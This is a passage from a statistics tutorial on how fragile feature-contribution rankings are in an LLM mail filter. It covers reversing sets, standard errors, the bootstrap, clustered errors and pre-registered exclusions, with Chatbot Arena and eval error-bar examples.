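| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing three Chatbot Arena votes changed which models were in the top five. Recalculating the ranking confirmed every reversal, but the search may have missed smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

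The two decisive votes were losses by second-place GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two votes moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview. The result mostly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied for first place, and it doesn't suggest that a few votes could move a weak model to the top.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. This is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gap between first and second place may have been larger. The researchers found that sensitivity depended on such gaps.

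For the mail filter, the equivalent would be to report "urgent wording and links are close, and their order depends on two emails" instead of giving only the ranking. This takes one more sentence but is much harder to misread.

### Standard errors and the bootstrap

A reversing set describes the emails that the analyst has. A standard error estimates how much a mean would typically vary between random samples of the same size:

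standard error = (standard deviation of the contributions) / √n

For urgent wording, the standard error is 2.354 / √100 = 0.235. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.07 to 0.99.

To compare two categories, the analyst should calculate their difference in each email and then find the standard error of those differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two categories in the same emails. It automatically accounts for any correlation between them:

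SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × correlation × SE(A) × SE(B)

Links contribute the same amount to every email here, so the difference between the two means has the same standard error as the mean for urgent wording, 0.235. The observed difference of 0.128 is about half of that, and its 95% interval runs from −0.33 to +0.59. The data are therefore compatible with either category having the higher mean across all the company's mail. If the observed figures were exactly right, the analyst would need about 1,300 emails for the difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors.

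Features in the same category can also rise together, which affects the category's standard error. Suppose the account-closure feature contributes 9 of the 12 logits in each unusual email and the deadline feature contributes 3. In the other emails, they contribute 0.04 and 0.01. Their standard errors are 0.176 and 0.059, which would combine to 0.186 if the features were independent. But both rise in the same four emails, so the category's standard error is 0.235. Adding the features' contributions within each email before calculating the standard error accounts for this.

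The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that the sample mean roughly follows a normal distribution, which is doubtful when four emails account for 91% of the total. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on this assumption with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The analyst draws 100 emails at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some emails appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates the means, and repeats the whole process thousands of times to see how often the ranking changes.

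In this dataset, the result depends only on K, the number of draws that land on one of the four unusual emails:

mean for urgent wording = 0.05 + 0.1195 × K

| K | Mean for urgent wording | Share of resamples | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.289 or less | 23% | Links |
| 3 | 0.409 | 20% | Urgent wording |
| 4 | 0.528 | 20% | Urgent wording |
| 5 or more | 0.648 or more | 37% | Urgent wording |

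About 23% of resamples reverse the ranking, and in another 20% urgent wording leads by less than 0.01. The middle 95% of resampled means run from about 0.17 to 1.01. Unlike the normal interval, this range extends further above 0.528 than below it, as one would expect with a few very large values.

The bootstrap can only reuse emails that the analyst has collected. If one email in 500 contributed 30 logits and the sample happened to contain none of these emails, every resample would rank links first, and the bootstrap would give no sign of a problem.

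More data wouldn't necessarily make the ranking less dependent on a few emails. If the company collected 10,000 emails with the same proportions, the lead of 0.128 would be more than five standard errors from zero, and almost no resample would reverse it. But removing 111 of the unusual emails, or 1.1% of the data, would still reverse it. Broderick and colleagues recommend their check in addition to standard errors because a large sample can establish with great confidence that urgent wording has the higher mean, even when that mean depends on a small part of the mail.

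### Emails from the same campaign

The standard error and the bootstrap above both treat the emails as independent. If the four unusual emails are copies of one fraudulent message with different names in the greeting, the company has seen this kind of message once, not four times, and both calculations understate the uncertainty.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. Miller gives the formula

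clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum over pairs in the same cluster of (xᵢ − mean)(xⱼ − mean)

where the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. A cluster is a group of related cases, such as a campaign. If the cases in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are positive and the standard error grows. For the four copies, there are 12 ordered pairs, each with a product of 11.472² = 131.6, so the added term is 0.158. The standard error rises from 0.235 to 0.46.

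The correction can be large in practice. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
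| MGSM | Translations of one question | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The bootstrap should likewise resample whole campaigns. The dataset has 97 campaigns, of which 96 are single emails and one is a group of four. If an analyst draws 97 campaigns with replacement, about 37% of resamples will omit the group of four. Links rank first in all of those resamples, so the share of reversals rises from 23% to 37%. *Sparse Readout Prism* resamples this way because its test cases include several wordings of the same prompt. For one group of models, it had 1,853 rows from 649 base cases, and it kept all versions of a case together in each of 400 resamples.

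Leaving out campaigns also reveals the masking. Removing a single email never reverses the ranking, but removing the one campaign lowers the mean for urgent wording to 0.05. A clustered standard error can't be very reliable when one cluster accounts for nearly all the variation, so it is more useful to conclude that the evidence for ranking urgent wording first comes from one message.

The mail filter answers in one token, so its margin for a given email is the same on every run. Models that reason before answering may produce a different margin each time, and several runs on one email also form a cluster. Miller advises averaging the runs within each item before calculating the standard error. Extra runs reduce the random variation within an email but don't replace additional emails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluating language models, supports paired comparisons and clusters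 of repeated answers.

### Counting signs

The ranking is fragile, but removing emails cannot overturn the weaker claim that urgent wording favours "Yes" throughout the sample, because its contribution is positive in all 100 emails.

The count also says something about other mail, if the emails are independent. Suppose the contribution is zero or negative in a share q of all the company's mail. The chance of drawing 100 positive emails in a row is

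(1 − q)¹⁰⁰

This is below 5% when q exceeds about 3%, so exceptions are probably rare. If some of the emails are copies, the analyst should count campaigns rather than emails, though 97 positive campaigns give almost the same limit.

The analyst can also count the emails in which each category contributes more. Links contribute more in 96 of the 100. This supports the claim that links contribute more in most emails, even if urgent wording has the higher mean.

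However, a sign count can be weaker evidence than it looks. If no feature in a category can favour "No", a result of 100 out of 100 follows from how the analyst built the category. The count also depends on the reference value. Urgent wording would contribute −0.15 in 96 of these emails if it were measured against the average of +0.2 for ordinary mail in the earlier example.

### Choosing features and exclusions before measuring

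The checks so far assume the analyst chose the categories before looking at the contributions. If the analyst instead searched many features and kept those with the highest means, some of those means will be high by luck.

Suppose 1,000 independent features have no average effect on the margin, and each sample mean has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The highest of the 1,000 means will typically be around +0.32 logits, more than three standard errors above zero, so that feature would look significant if tested alone. It would also look significant in a bootstrap that resamples only that feature, because the bootstrap would not repeat the search that found it.

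The remedy is to choose features using one half of the emails and measure their contributions on the other half. A feature chosen only by luck should then contribute about zero on average. When Tiwari and colleagues split their statements this way, the features that ranked highly on both lists lost much of their lead.

Splitting the 100 emails in half also shows how unstable the ranking is. Urgent wording ranks first in both halves only if each half receives exactly two of the unusual emails, which happens in 38% of random splits. In the rest, the halves disagree. If the unusual emails are copies from one campaign, the analyst should keep them in the same half. Otherwise, the second half would partly repeat the first and seem to confirm whatever the analyst found there.

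Splitting the test set leaves fewer emails in each half, which makes the estimates less precise. With only 100 emails and such rare large values, it may be better to collect a new test set than to divide this one.

Exclusion rules need the same discipline. After seeing the plot, an analyst who expected links to matter most might exclude contributions above 10 logits as errors, while one who expected urgent wording to matter most might keep them. Each could defend the decision, but they would publish opposite rankings.

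It is safer to write the rules before calculating any contributions, and to base them on something other than the contributions. For example, the analyst might exclude emails that exceed the model's maximum length or contain no readable text. *Sparse Readout Prism* similarly excluded the Gemma models before scoring, because of their softcap.

### When the unusual emails are the finding

A security specialist might object to reducing the influence of four emails, because fraud is rare and the emails that matter most for filtering may be the ones that look unusual in a dataset. If urgent wording adds 12 logits to messages that threaten the recipient with arrest, that is probably more important than the 0.05 it adds to ordinary newsletters, but a median or a trimmed mean would hide it.

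The objection is right that influence alone is no reason to exclude an email. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that depend on a few cases as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. But the objection doesn't justify reporting only the mean, which hides the four emails as much as the median does. Readers can't tell from a mean of 0.528 that any email has a contribution of 12.

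The analyst should read the influential emails, which takes a few minutes when there are only four. What to do next depends on what they are:

| What the emails turn out to be | What to do with them |
|---|---|
| Errors, such as emails that the software pasted into the prompt twice | Correct them and recalculate, or exclude them and report how many there were |
| Copies of one message | Count them once when describing kinds of fraud, but keep all four when measuring the filter's workload |
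| A real subgroup, such as threats of arrest | Keep them and report the subgroup separately |

Counting the copies once gives urgent wording a mean of 0.173 over 97 campaigns, which puts links first.

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, and it judged both to differ from what a typical user would prefer. This doesn't show that the votes were mistakes, because strong models sometimes give poor answers and users are entitled to unusual preferences. Deleting every surprising defeat from a leaderboard would favour the models that people already expected to win. The analyst should therefore apply any correction to all the emails with the same fault, including those that don't affect the ranking.

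If the four emails are a real subgroup, they are worth studying more than the other 96. The analyst can remove the urgent-wording features from each email and check whether the filter then classifies it differently. Four examples are too few to describe the subgroup well, but if the subgroup makes up 4% of the company's mail, another 1,000 emails should contain about 40 more.

The analyst should report the results with and without these emails, whatever they turn out to be. If they are a real subgroup, the report might read: "Urgent wording contributed +0.53 on average, or +0.05 without four emails that threatened arrest. In those four it contributed +12. Links contributed +0.40 in every email." The administrator can then see that urgent wording ranks above links in total, but that links contribute more in most emails.

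### Links pass every check

The contribution of links passes all these checks. Its mean, median and trimmed mean are all 0.40, and removing or resampling cases doesn't change them, so the pattern holds across the whole sample.

However, a contribution of exactly 0.40 in every email should make the analyst suspicious. Real emails contain different links, and some contain none, so the contribution of a feature that responded to links would probably vary. The "links" features may instead be responding to the instruction in the prompt, in which case their label is wrong. A component that adds nearly the same amount whatever the text, like the attention head that Janiak and colleagues studied, would also pass all of these checks.

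Even if the label is right, resampling emails can't show that the contribution affects the answer. If later layers erase the contribution in every email, it will look just as stable across resamples. Resampling also can't reveal the changes in ranking between retrained models that Caraker and colleagues studied, because the model stays the same. The analyst has to change the links and run the model again to find out whether these features respond to them.
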